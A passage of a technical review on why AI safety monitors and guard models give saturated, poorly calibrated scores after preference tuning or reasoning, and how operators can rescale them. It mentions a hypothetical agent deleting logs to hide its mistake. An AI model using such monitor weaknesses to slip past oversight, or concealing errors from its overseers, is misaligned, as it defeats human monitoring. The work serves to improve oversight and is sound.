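The case against preference tuning is stronger for prompted chat models than for guard models, because they have had no classification training that could also explain their scores. Their verdicts on safety texts are nearly certain, like those of tuned models on exam questions. On exam questions, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found that the matching base models were much less overconfident under the same prompt, so it is reasonable to expect that tuning makes safety verdicts more confident too. It is much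 less clear that tuning consistently makes models more likely, or less likely, to flag a text. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 are both tuned, yet one flagged 85% of the harmless texts and the other flagged 10%.

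## Asking the model to write its confidence

An operator who distrusts a tuned model's token probabilities can ask the model to write a probability instead. Much of the case for this goes back to Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023). *Just Ask for Calibration* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues also compared Llama 2 70B before and after tuning and found that RLHF generally made its probabilities worse.

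In their simplest prompt, Tian and colleagues asked the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. In another, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, because psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. They compared these stated probabilities with the model's own answer probabilities, which they estimated by drawing ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. The table averages ECE over the three datasets.

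| Model in Tian and colleagues | Ten samples | Written, one guess | Written, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.107 |
| GPT-4 | 0.247 | 0.192 | 0.098 |
| Claude 1 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.199 |
| Claude 2 | 0.226 | 0.207 | 0.131 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.274 | 0.218 | 0.135 |

Tian and colleagues report that written probabilities often cut ECE by about 50%. The four-guess prompt came close to that, cutting the average in this table by 47%, but the one-guess prompt cut it by only 14%. The difference matters for monitors because a yes-or-no verdict allows only two guesses. An operator could ask for separate probabilities of "harmful" and "harmless", but the study didn't test anything like that.

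Better calibration also didn't guarantee better ranking. Tian and colleagues measured accuracy on the most confident answers and averaged it over every share of answers kept. With one guess, this average fell for Llama from 0.865 to 0.793 on TriviaQA and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ, although its ECE improved on both. Part of the drop may come from differences in the answers the two methods produced.

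### Why later comparisons disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers estimate the model's probabilities. Tian and colleagues used samples because most closed models didn't reveal token probabilities. For Claude they kept the default setting, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together hold at least 70% of the probability. If one token had a probability of 75%, Claude would produce it every time, and ten samples would put its probability at 100%. The small number of samples probably mattered less, since using twenty for GPT-3.5 made no meaningful difference.

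Even with exact token probabilities, the prompt can determine whether they or the model's written confidence perform better. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each model's answer and written probability fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring the answer's token probabilities. It tested five tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for twenty pairings.

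| Score in Kim and Kang | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The written probability ranked answers better than one version of the token probability and worse than the other. Counting only clear reversals, the method with the higher AUROC changed between the two versions in eight of the twenty pairings. The average token probability rose from 15% after the bare question to 73% in the original prompt, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence, which makes a name on its own an improbable reply. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess removed most of the difference in ranking. A monitor's one-token score resembles the last row of the table, because the monitor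 is prompted for exactly the word whose probability the operator reads.

The difficulty of the questions matters too, because a model that habitually writes 90% has little calibration error when it is usually right. GPT-4's one-guess ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA but 0.350 on TruthfulQA. It expressed less confidence on TruthfulQA, but still far too much. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports written confidence 60 to 78 points above accuracy, so the models were right at most 40% of the time. On the same questions, written confidence was also 25 to 60 points above token confidence. Asking about every option, as in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, has a similar effect to asking harder questions, since most options are wrong.

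Small models seem especially prone to writing high confidence scores. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters write near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. The paper also cites tests in which the written confidence of seven frontier models failed a validity check, so using a larger model may not be enough to fix the problem.

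There is still a reason in principle to prefer the written number. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model maximizes accuracy by always giving its best answer, so the probability that it gives an answer should differ from the probability that the answer is right. If so, only a written number could express the probability that the answer is right. But the model also needs an incentive to write an accurate number, and preference tuning seems to give it the wrong incentive.

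### How reward models favour high numbers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering commonsense questions. They compared a supervised version of Llama 3 8B with one also trained with RLHF, and made the same comparison for a model tuned with DPO. The preference-tuned models mostly used the top of the scale, while the supervised ones used a wider range of scores.

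To find out why, Leng and colleagues took pairs of replies from RewardBench, a benchmark where one reply in each pair is better. They made two copies of a reply and added a line stating a confidence between 7 and 10 to one, and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher number higher, whether the reply was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse reply had a high number and the better reply a low one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than before.

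Under the formula for the ideal tuned model, a small bias of this kind can have a large effect. If writing 9 earns 0.2 more reward than writing 5, and $\beta$ is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of 9 over 5 by $e^2$, or about 7.4, whether the answer is right or wrong.

Leng and colleagues tried two repairs, neither of which needs correct answers. The first retrains the reward model on copies of existing preference pairs with random high and low confidence scores added. Write $R(g,h)$ for the reward of the good reply with a high score, $R(g,l)$ for the good reply with a low score, and use $b$ for the bad reply. The loss is

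$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(g,h)-R(g,l)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(R(b,l)-R(b,h)\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred. The loss falls as the reward model learns to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones.

The second repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. The training program removes the confidence score from the reply, gets a reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With the written confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

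$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

If a reply scores 1 above average, writing 90% adds 0.8 to its reward. If it scores 1 below average, writing 90% subtracts 0.8 and writing 10% adds 0.8.

The next table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning, averaged over six question sets. The third row is a control that kept the original reward model but, like both repairs, included requests for a confidence score in some training prompts.

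| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 51% | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 54% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| RLHF with confidence prompts, original reward model | 54% | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| RLHF with retrained reward model | 54% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| RLHF with adjusted reward | 54% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The control gives the clearest evidence that the reward model's bias does harm. On two of the six sets, the control's ECE equaled its error rate and its AUROC was exactly 0.5, as happens when a model writes the maximum score every time.

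Ordinary RLHF, without those prompts, had a much smaller effect. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough average confidence of 94% before RLHF and 95% after it. The supervised model already wrote very high confidence scores, so RLHF can't be the main cause of the high scores in this case. For Llama in this setting, ECE fell on four of the six sets, partly because accuracy rose, although Leng and colleagues describe ordinary RLHF as making calibration worse. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose slightly on most of the sets.

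Both repairs lowered ECE with little effect on the quality of ordinary chat replies. A DPO version of the first repair also lowered ECE. But the repaired models' written confidence scores still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On grade-school maths questions answered without reasoning, the model with the adjusted reward got 10% right, while its written confidence averaged about 91%.

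The adjusted reward is also linear in $s$, so a fully optimized model would write 100% whenever the reply is likely to beat the average and 0% otherwise. *ConfTuner* (2025) avoids this problem by training the written number with a loss that is lowest when the number is as close as possible to the true probability.

### Whether the signal survives tuning

A model that writes 90% for every answer may lack information about which answers are right, or it may have that information and not use it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the information in the activations, the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer. They studied base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

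Each model first answered questions many times, and a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, was fitted to predict how often the model would be right. In the Qwen base model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would write. The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, so knowing the direction that best predicted the written number would reveal almost nothing about the direction that best predicted accuracy.

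The direction for written confidence also controls the number. Miao and Ungar used eleven prompts to push the model toward different levels of confidence on the same question, then subtracted the average activations for low numbers from those for high numbers. Adding the resulting vector while the model writes its confidence raises the number, and subtracting it lowers the number. Vectors from the base models also worked on the tuned models:

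| Tuned model | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39% | 88% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 88% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 63% | 90% |

To correct the written number, Miao and Ungar first used the accuracy probe to estimate the chance that the model would answer a question correctly. They then added or subtracted enough of the vector to make the model write that estimate, averaging over 50 samples. On competition maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. These results appear to be for the base models.

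Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its own accuracy but fails to express it. The evidence for this is good in base models but weaker in tuned ones, because they transferred the vector that sets the written number from base to tuned models, not the accuracy probe. The experiment shows that tuning keeps the control for written confidence in place and raises its usual setting. It doesn't directly show that tuned models keep the information about their own accuracy, but their token probabilities still rank answers fairly well, which suggests that they keep much of it.

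The mismatch also exists before tuning, so preference tuning can't have created all of it. The corrected number is only as good as the probe, which needs labelled examples. An operator who has a working probe could use its output as the score and skip the steering.

Miao and Ungar found that when a single prompt asked for both a confidence rating and a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the similarity reached +0.26. Asking a monitor for its confidence score in a separate call may therefore help, though they tested only small models on questions with known answers.

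### Averaging over the possible scores

Written scores also lose information because the model has to settle on one number. Suppose that before tuning, a model has a 20% chance of giving one text a 9 and an 80% chance of giving it a 5, while for another text the chances are 60% and 40%. The most likely score is 5 for the first text and 9 for the second. If tuning multiplies the odds of a 9 by 7.4, the chances of a 9 rise to 65% and 92%, so the most likely score becomes 9 for both texts. The probability-weighted average scores, 7.6 and 8.7, still differ.

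*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this kind of averaging on GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of chat replies by scoring them or saying which was better. In 92 of 120 comparisons, averaging over the judgment tokens picked the better reply more often than taking the most likely token. Many of those comparisons share a judge or a dataset, so they amount to far fewer than 120 independent tests.

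The gains were largest when the judges scored one reply at a time, from 1 to 9, without reasoning first. This setting is also the closest to a monitor's. The table shows how often the better reply got the higher score on RewardBench, with ties counting as half.

| Judge in Wang and colleagues | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% |
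| Mistral 7B | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both replies in 17% of pairs, and the average score picked the better reply in 72% of those. Since a tie already counts as half correct, this adds $0.17 \times (0.72 - 0.5)$, or 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 4.0.

Asking for a finer scale is not a good substitute. When Wang and colleagues changed the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, in 20% of pairs. Llama's tied less often, but its accuracy didn't improve.

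To compute the average, the operator needs the probability of every score at the point where the model writes it. Some models split numbers into several tokens, which complicates this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model's reply begin with "0." and reads the probabilities $P(d)$ of the ten digits that could come next:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

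If the digit 9 has a probability of 60%, 8 has 30% and 3 has 10%, the score is 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86. The added 0.05 puts each digit at the middle of its range, so the score can't go below 5% or above 95%. A monitor can still rank texts by this score, but if only one text in a thousand is harmful, a minimum of 5% is far too high for the score to be used as a probability.

The average requires token probabilities, unlike a plain written score. An operator who has only text can approximate it by running the prompt several times, at extra cost. An operator who has token probabilities could also read the one-token score, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare that score with the average. Neither method can recover a ranking that the model's probabilities don't contain. For example, the judge that wrote 100 for nearly every agent run did no better on its one-token score.

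### Rating someone else's text

Most of these studies measure models' confidence in their own answers, while a monitor judges text from another system. Judging another system's text removes the extra confidence that models show in answers presented as their own, but it doesn't make the written number informative.

Kim and Kang gave models answers they had not written and asked only for the probability that each was correct. Correct answers got only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer got the higher number in 32% of pairs and the same number in 46%, so with ties counted as half, it ranked higher 55% of the time. Wording had a larger effect. On trivia questions, the standard form of a correct answer got 11.4 points more than an equally correct listed alternative.

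A monitor may do better than this because the evidence it needs is often in the transcript, whereas answering a trivia question depends on what the model remembers. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests a task closer to monitoring. Its judges read 400 records of a simulated customer-support agent, 300 of which contained one planted fault, and stated their confidence in each verdict. The accuracies below are calculated from the reported detection and false-alarm rates, and the last column is estimated from accuracy and ECE.

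| Judge in Mohammadi | Correct verdicts | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, checking every step | 89% | 0.033 | 86% to 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checking every step | 74% | 0.148 | about 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, seeing only the request and final reply | 63% | 0.253 | about 88% |

All three judges seem to have been about 90% confident on average, although their accuracy ranged from 63% to 89%. The first judge's excellent ECE may mean only that its accuracy happened to be close to the confidence it usually stated. Llama flagged all 100 faultless runs, but its ECE was still moderate because three quarters of the runs were faulty. If a judge states nearly the same confidence with every verdict, that confidence adds almost nothing to a plain yes or no.

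*LiteSearch-VL* (2026) reports a more extreme case of the same pattern. A model graded another system's answers and rated its own confidence as 0, 1 or 2. It chose 2 in all 14,400 judgments. Most of these were simple comparisons with a reference answer, so high confidence was often reasonable, but the score was useless for finding the doubtful cases.

The results from Wang and colleagues are more encouraging, since their judges also rated text from other systems. When the judges again scored replies one at a time without reasoning, averaging over the score tokens improved accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench by 1.2 points for GPT-4o and by 2.6 to 3.9 points for the smaller judges. But each comparison was between two replies to the same prompt, while a monitor has to rank texts from many different conversations on one scale.

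## Scores read after the model has reasoned

Averaging over the score tokens works less well when the judge writes an explanation before scoring. Wang and colleagues found that a short explanation cut the average spread of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving little variation to average over. The problem is worse for monitors that reason before giving a yes-or-no verdict.

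### What the verdict token measures

A language model computes the probability of each token from all the text before it, including text it has just written. If the model gives its verdict without reasoning first, that text is the operator's instructions and the transcript, so the probability of "yes" depends on how strongly the transcript points to harm. If the model reasons first, it may write "The agent deleted the logs to hide its mistake, which meets the criteria for harm" just before the verdict. "Yes" is then nearly certain because "no" would contradict that sentence, even if the model could easily have written the opposite on another run.

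*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports this problem in judges that had to write their reasons before choosing one of four verdicts. The verdict token then "transcribes" a choice already made in the written reasons, so a tiny probability for another verdict doesn't show that the other verdict was never a serious possibility.

The remaining uncertainty lies in which chain of reasoning the model happens to write. For a text $x$, the model's overall probability of ending with "yes" is an average over all possible chains $c$:

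$$P(\text{yes}\mid x) = \sum_c P(c\mid x)\,P(\text{yes}\mid x,c)$$

A single run samples one chain of reasoning and gives only the probability of the verdict given that chain. If an operator runs the monitor ten times on the same text, seven chains might end in "harmful" with a one-token score of 0.999, and three in "harmless" with a score of 0.001. The average is 0.7 × 0.999 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 0.70, but no single run gives a score near that.

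The operator should average the probabilities here, not the log-odds. Seven of the ten log-odds are 6.9 and three are −6.9, so their average is 2.8, which corresponds to 94%. If the token scores had been 0.99999 and 0.00001, the same split would have given 99%.

The lack of intermediate scores matters most when the threshold is strict. If each text in a large harmless set has a 5% chance of producing a chain that ends in "harmful", then on a single run about 5% of them score 0.999, the same as plainly harmful texts. An operator who can accept only 1% false positives has to set the threshold above 0.999, and then catches almost no harmful texts. Averaging each text's score over many runs would have separated these texts, at 5%, from the one above, at 70%.

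Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how confident a model is in its final answer token when its reasoning chains reach different answers. Qwen2.5-7B answered each of 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times, writing out its reasoning each time. In runs whose answer differed from the most common one, the median gap in log-probability between the chosen letter and the next best was still at least 20.4, or odds of about 700 million to one.

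Among runs of the same question, the size of this gap didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Across questions it helped a little, since a gap above 10 was 5.9 percentage points more common among right answers than wrong ones. The comparison across questions is the relevant one for a monitor, which ranks different texts against each other.

Althoubi (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, that a confident answer token in Qwen3-8B predicts a correct answer with reasoning switched off and a wrong one with it switched on. But the evidence is the sign of the confidence signal's weight in a formula that combines six signals, including agreement among samples. A signal can have a negative weight in such a formula and still predict correct answers on its own. In Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes.

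### ResponseGuard and a guard that reasons

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, reports the most extreme scores. Na tested GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter guard model that reads text and images and writes about 238 tokens before its verdict. Almost all of its verdict-token scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, and it kept only about 10% of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%.

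Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, has 2 billion parameters and gives a probability of harm in a single pass, without generating text. Its ECE was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Handing over the half of the cases with the least confident scores reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5% on the rest. It took 0.07 seconds per verdict, compared with about 10 seconds for GuardReasoner-VL.

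The verdicts themselves were about equally good. ResponseGuard had an F1 of 77.3 on replies, compared with 76.6 for GuardReasoner-VL. GuardReasoner-VL led on prompts by 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because of the two sets with images.

This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because the two guards also differ in other ways. Both learned from the same 123,093 examples, but Na discarded the written reasoning when training ResponseGuard. Na also started from a different model, one built to turn text and images into vectors for search, and added a small output layer that keeps log-odds within ±10. GuardReasoner-VL's developers used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. Any of these choices could explain the difference in scores. Na also reports no ECE for GuardReasoner-VL and no recall at 1% false positives for ResponseGuard, so the headline figures for the two guards use different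 measures.

Rounding may have contributed too, since Na ran the models in bfloat16, where scores just below 1 round to 1. But rounding can't explain the pile-up at zero, because bfloat16 represents very small numbers well.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) avoid most of these problems in *Reasoning's Razor* by testing each model with and without reasoning. The tasks were judging whether a prompt or reply is safe and detecting hallucinations, meaning answers that a supplied document doesn't support. For models that reason by default, such as QwQ-32B, they switched reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning block. In both modes, they read the probabilities of the two verdict tokens. The table gives averages over nine safety datasets and six hallucination datasets.

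| Model in Chegini and colleagues | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, no reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | | |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ 32B, prompted | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
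| **Hallucination** | | | | |
| Lynx 8B, fine-tuned | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| QwQ 32B, prompted | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 pairings of model and task, but lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19. The drop in recall ranged from about one percentage point to 26.

With reasoning and a threshold of 50%, the fine-tuned Llama guard caught 77% of harmful texts but also flagged 15% of harmless ones. Most of its scores were within 0.1 of either end of the scale, and its wrong flags scored about as high as its correct ones. Raising the threshold enough to cut false positives from 15% to 1% therefore loses correct flags too, because the scores barely separate the two groups. On one set of replies, the guard caught 97% of the harmful ones at the 50% threshold but none at 1% false positives. Without reasoning, it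 caught 78% at 1% false positives.

Fine-tuning seems to have increased the loss of recall from reasoning. When it was only prompted, the same Llama model had a recall of 31.8% without reasoning and 29.5% with it. After Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples that contained written reasoning followed by a verdict, its recall rose to 40.0% without reasoning but fell to 13.8% with it. Such training probably teaches the model to make its verdict follow strictly from what it has written.

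Chegini and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after each token and read the verdict at that point. In one false alarm, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average over many false alarms also rose steadily toward certainty. They take this as evidence that reasoning inflates confidence in errors. But the near-certainty at the end is stronger evidence than the rise, because they selected cases that ended in a wrong "unsafe" verdict, and scores in such cases would tend to rise even if the model updated sensibly.

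Reasoning can still give higher recall at a strict threshold if it removes enough mistakes. On CovidQA, a hallucination set about medical questions, QwQ wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the good answers after reasoning. The threshold therefore needed little tightening to reach a 1% false positive rate, where recall was 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning. The same is probably true of the Claude Code monitor, whose reasoning stage lowered the false positive rate to 0.4% without a threshold. The lost gradation in the scores hardly matters if the false positive rate after reasoning is already close to the rate the reviewers can handle, and comparing the two is the quickest check for an operator.

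Reasoning also compares better when the limit on false positives is looser, at least where it improves the verdicts a lot. On hallucinations, QwQ's recall was about the same with and without reasoning at 3% false positives, but higher with reasoning at 5%. On safety, where reasoning had barely improved its accuracy, recall at 5% false positives was still lower with reasoning (40%) than without (59%).

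Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, reports similar figures for guards that read only text. A reasoning guard had 10.1% recall at a 1% false positive rate, while a small classifier that outputs only a label had 44.8%. The classifier has a different architecture, so the gap isn't due to reasoning alone. In a controlled test of accuracy, Na trained Llama 3.2 1B on the same data with and without the written reasoning, and the F1 scores were 81.35 and 81.42, respectively.

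The results of these three papers are not fully independent. Both reasoning guards that Na tested come from the GuardReasoner project, and Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned their safety guard on that project's data. The prompted models are the main evidence that the effect is more general.

### Written scores after reasoning

If the verdict token's probability no longer reflects the model's uncertainty, the model could instead write a number after reasoning, as in Martin and Roger's work. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ on the safety datasets, prompting it for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100.

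| Recall of QwQ at 1% false positives | No reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-token score | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Written confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the written score and worsened the token score, which left the two about equal. Both were much worse than the token score taken without reasoning. The written score had zero recall on several datasets, probably because too many texts shared the highest numbers.

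The gain for written scores fits the results of Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets, and the reasoning models expressed better-calibrated confidence in 33 of 36 settings. They credit habits such as trying another approach and backtracking, which let the model revise its confidence as it reasons. In contrast, *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning raises models' confidence in their answers, especially wrong ones, and worsens calibration for most models. Differences in how confidence was read out may explain much of the conflict, though the two studies also used different models and questions.

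### Averaging over several runs

Running the monitor several times and averaging the scores estimates $P(\text{yes}\mid x)$ directly. This helps only if the chains disagree, and in the guards that Na studied they rarely did. Two chains that GuardReasoner-VL generated for the same text led to different verdicts only 2.5% of the time, or 7.8% when there was an image. If 70% of a text's chains lead to one verdict and 30% to the other, two chains will disagree 42% of the time. If every text with mixed verdicts split this way, only about 6% of texts would have mixed verdicts, and the average scores for the rest would be zero or one. In these guards, both the verdict token and the distribution over chains have lost most of their gradation.

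Reasoning also made samples agree more often on wrong answers in Althoubi's experiments, which used the same Qwen3 weights with the reasoning mode on and off. With ten-option exam questions and the 8-billion-parameter model, two wrong answers to the same question matched 75% of the time with reasoning and 60% without. Agreement among eight samples still predicted correctness well, with an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 with reasoning on and slightly higher with it off. Althoubi also tried weighting each sample's vote by a measure of its confidence, but none of the 280 combinations tested was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

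Agreement among repeated runs can't correct a model that is consistently wrong. In Bahuguna's study, voting over 64 runs raised Qwen's overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered its expected accuracy on 57% of the questions. Even where the runs agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time.

Results are better for judges that write a short explanation before the score. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 rate four replies to each request from 1 to 10, with its built-in reasoning switched off. With one rating per reply, the best reply scored highest on 71.7% of requests. Averaging eight ratings raised that to 81.5%, and the first three ratings gave about 70% of the gain. On the safety requests, the share rose from 87.3% to 92.1%.

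Much of the 10-point gain comes from a drop in ties, which Lail and Markham count as failures. Ties fell from 20.4% of requests to 4.5%. If each tie had been between the best reply and one other, and a coin toss had settled it, the gain would have been about 2 points. For a monitor with a strict threshold, though, breaking ties at the top of the scale is necessary.

Eight runs cost five times as much as one, not eight, because the provider charged for the input only once. If $f$ is the share of a single run's cost that comes from the text the model writes, then $k$ runs cost

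$$1 + (k-1)f$$

times as much as one run. Here $f$ was about 0.57, so each extra run cost 57% of the first. A monitor that reads a long transcript and writes a few lines might have $f = 0.1$, and eight runs would then cost only 1.7 times as much as one. With a short text and long reasoning, $f$ might be 0.9 and the factor 7.3.

The operator can use less compute by running the monitor once with reasoning and once without, then averaging the two scores. The run without reasoning generates only one token. If the score after reasoning is 1 and the score without reasoning is $s$, the average is $(1+s)/2$, so the texts that reasoning flags are ranked by their scores without reasoning. This works well only if the operator averages probabilities, because the extreme score would dominate an average of log-odds.

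On CovidQA, this average gave QwQ a recall of 79.2% at 1% false positives, better than either mode alone. Chegini and colleagues say the combination consistently matches or beats the better mode, which slightly overstates their results. On the safety datasets, prompted Qwen2.5 32B had a recall of 33.0% with the average, compared with 36.1% without reasoning and 24.1% with it. Its accuracy with the average was 82.2%, slightly higher than in either mode.

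The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ's recall after reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. Recall was still better overall when they read the token probability without having the model reason first.

Forcing an immediate verdict can also misrepresent the judge's view. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) compares the verdict a judge would write with the one given by its first-token probabilities. These verdicts can differ when the judge would have begun with an explanation, and the paper predicts more disagreement under prompts that invite reasoning. A low combined probability for the two verdict tokens would reveal many of these cases.

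### Why this is a different effect from preference tuning

When a model's reasoning ends "so this is harmful", the verdict "harmful" almost always follows, so even an ideal base model would give that token a probability near 1. This is a correct prediction of the text, and the error comes from treating it as the probability of harm. Preference tuning, however, can distort the probability of a verdict that the model gives without reasoning first.

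Turning reasoning on or off doesn't change a model's weights, so differences in training can't explain a difference between the two modes. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning disrupted the calibration of base models that were well calibrated without it.

The two effects also need different fixes. If tuning has simply stretched the log-odds, temperature scaling can undo it. After reasoning, however, a text's rank depends partly on which chain of thought the model happened to write. Temperature scaling divides all the log-odds by the same number, so it would make the scores look more moderate without changing their order.

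These effects can add up. Training can make the verdict follow more strictly from the reasoning, as it seems to have done in the fine-tuned Llama guard, and it can make the reasoning chains more alike. An operator can check which effect dominates in a particular monitor by scoring a few hundred texts with reasoning switched off. If the scores spread out, reasoning was causing most of the saturation. If they still cluster at the extremes, the model's training is probably the cause, and running more chains is unlikely to help much.

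## Rescaling the scores of a tuned model

When training has pushed a monitor's scores toward the ends of the scale, the operator can correct the scores without changing the model. The table lists five ways to do this, where $\ell$ is the log-odds that the monitor gives a text.

| Method | Corrected log-odds | Data needed | Distortion it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\ell/T$ | Labelled texts | Stretching |
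| Platt scaling | $a\ell + b$ | Labelled texts | Stretching and a constant shift |
| Isotonic regression | Any non-decreasing function of $\ell$ | Many labelled texts | Any distortion that keeps the order |
| Contextual calibration | $\ell - \ell_0$ | One run on a blank text | A constant shift, if a blank text ought to score 50% |
| Batch calibration | $\ell - \bar{\ell}$ | Unlabelled traffic | A constant shift, if about half the traffic is harmful |

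### Corrections fitted on labelled texts

In temperature scaling, the operator chooses the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled texts. A temperature above 1 moves every score toward 50%. At $T = 2.5$ a score of 99% becomes 86%, and at $T = 9$ it becomes 62%.

If tuning has multiplied the log-odds by 5, dividing them by a temperature of 5 restores them. But a temperature can't undo a constant shift in the log-odds, because log-odds of 0 stay at 0 at any temperature. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) proves that changing the temperature never changes a score of 50% or moves a text's score from one side of 50% to the other.

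The earlier example with eight texts had both problems, since its log-odds were multiplied by 5 and then raised by 10. Dividing by 5 leaves every text's log-odds 2 too high. One harmless text scored 12% before tuning, but its new log-odds are 0, so it stays at 50% at any temperature. Minimizing the log loss on the eight texts gives a temperature of about 9 rather than 5, because a temperature can make the false alarms less confident only by also pushing every other score toward 50%.

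Platt scaling adds the missing offset. A slope of 0.2 and an offset of −2 recover the original log-odds of all eight texts exactly. According to *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), fitting on the log-odds rather than the raw probability leaves already calibrated scores unchanged, with a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. The paper splits its labels into ten parts and corrects each part with the slope and offset fitted on the other nine, so every label is used for both fitting and testing.

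Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the offset, and *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) concludes that leaving out the offset is usually unnecessary. In its tests, Platt scaling did consistently well, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective and in the worst case raised expected calibration error by 0.19.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability of harm. The procedure sorts the labelled texts by score and starts with 1 for each harmful text and 0 for each harmless one. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the procedure merges the two and gives both their average, repeating this until no such pair remains. In the eight-text example, the sorted labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 become 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1. The method's weakness is that, with so few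 labels, it creates new ties and gives six of the eight texts a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

### Corrections without labels

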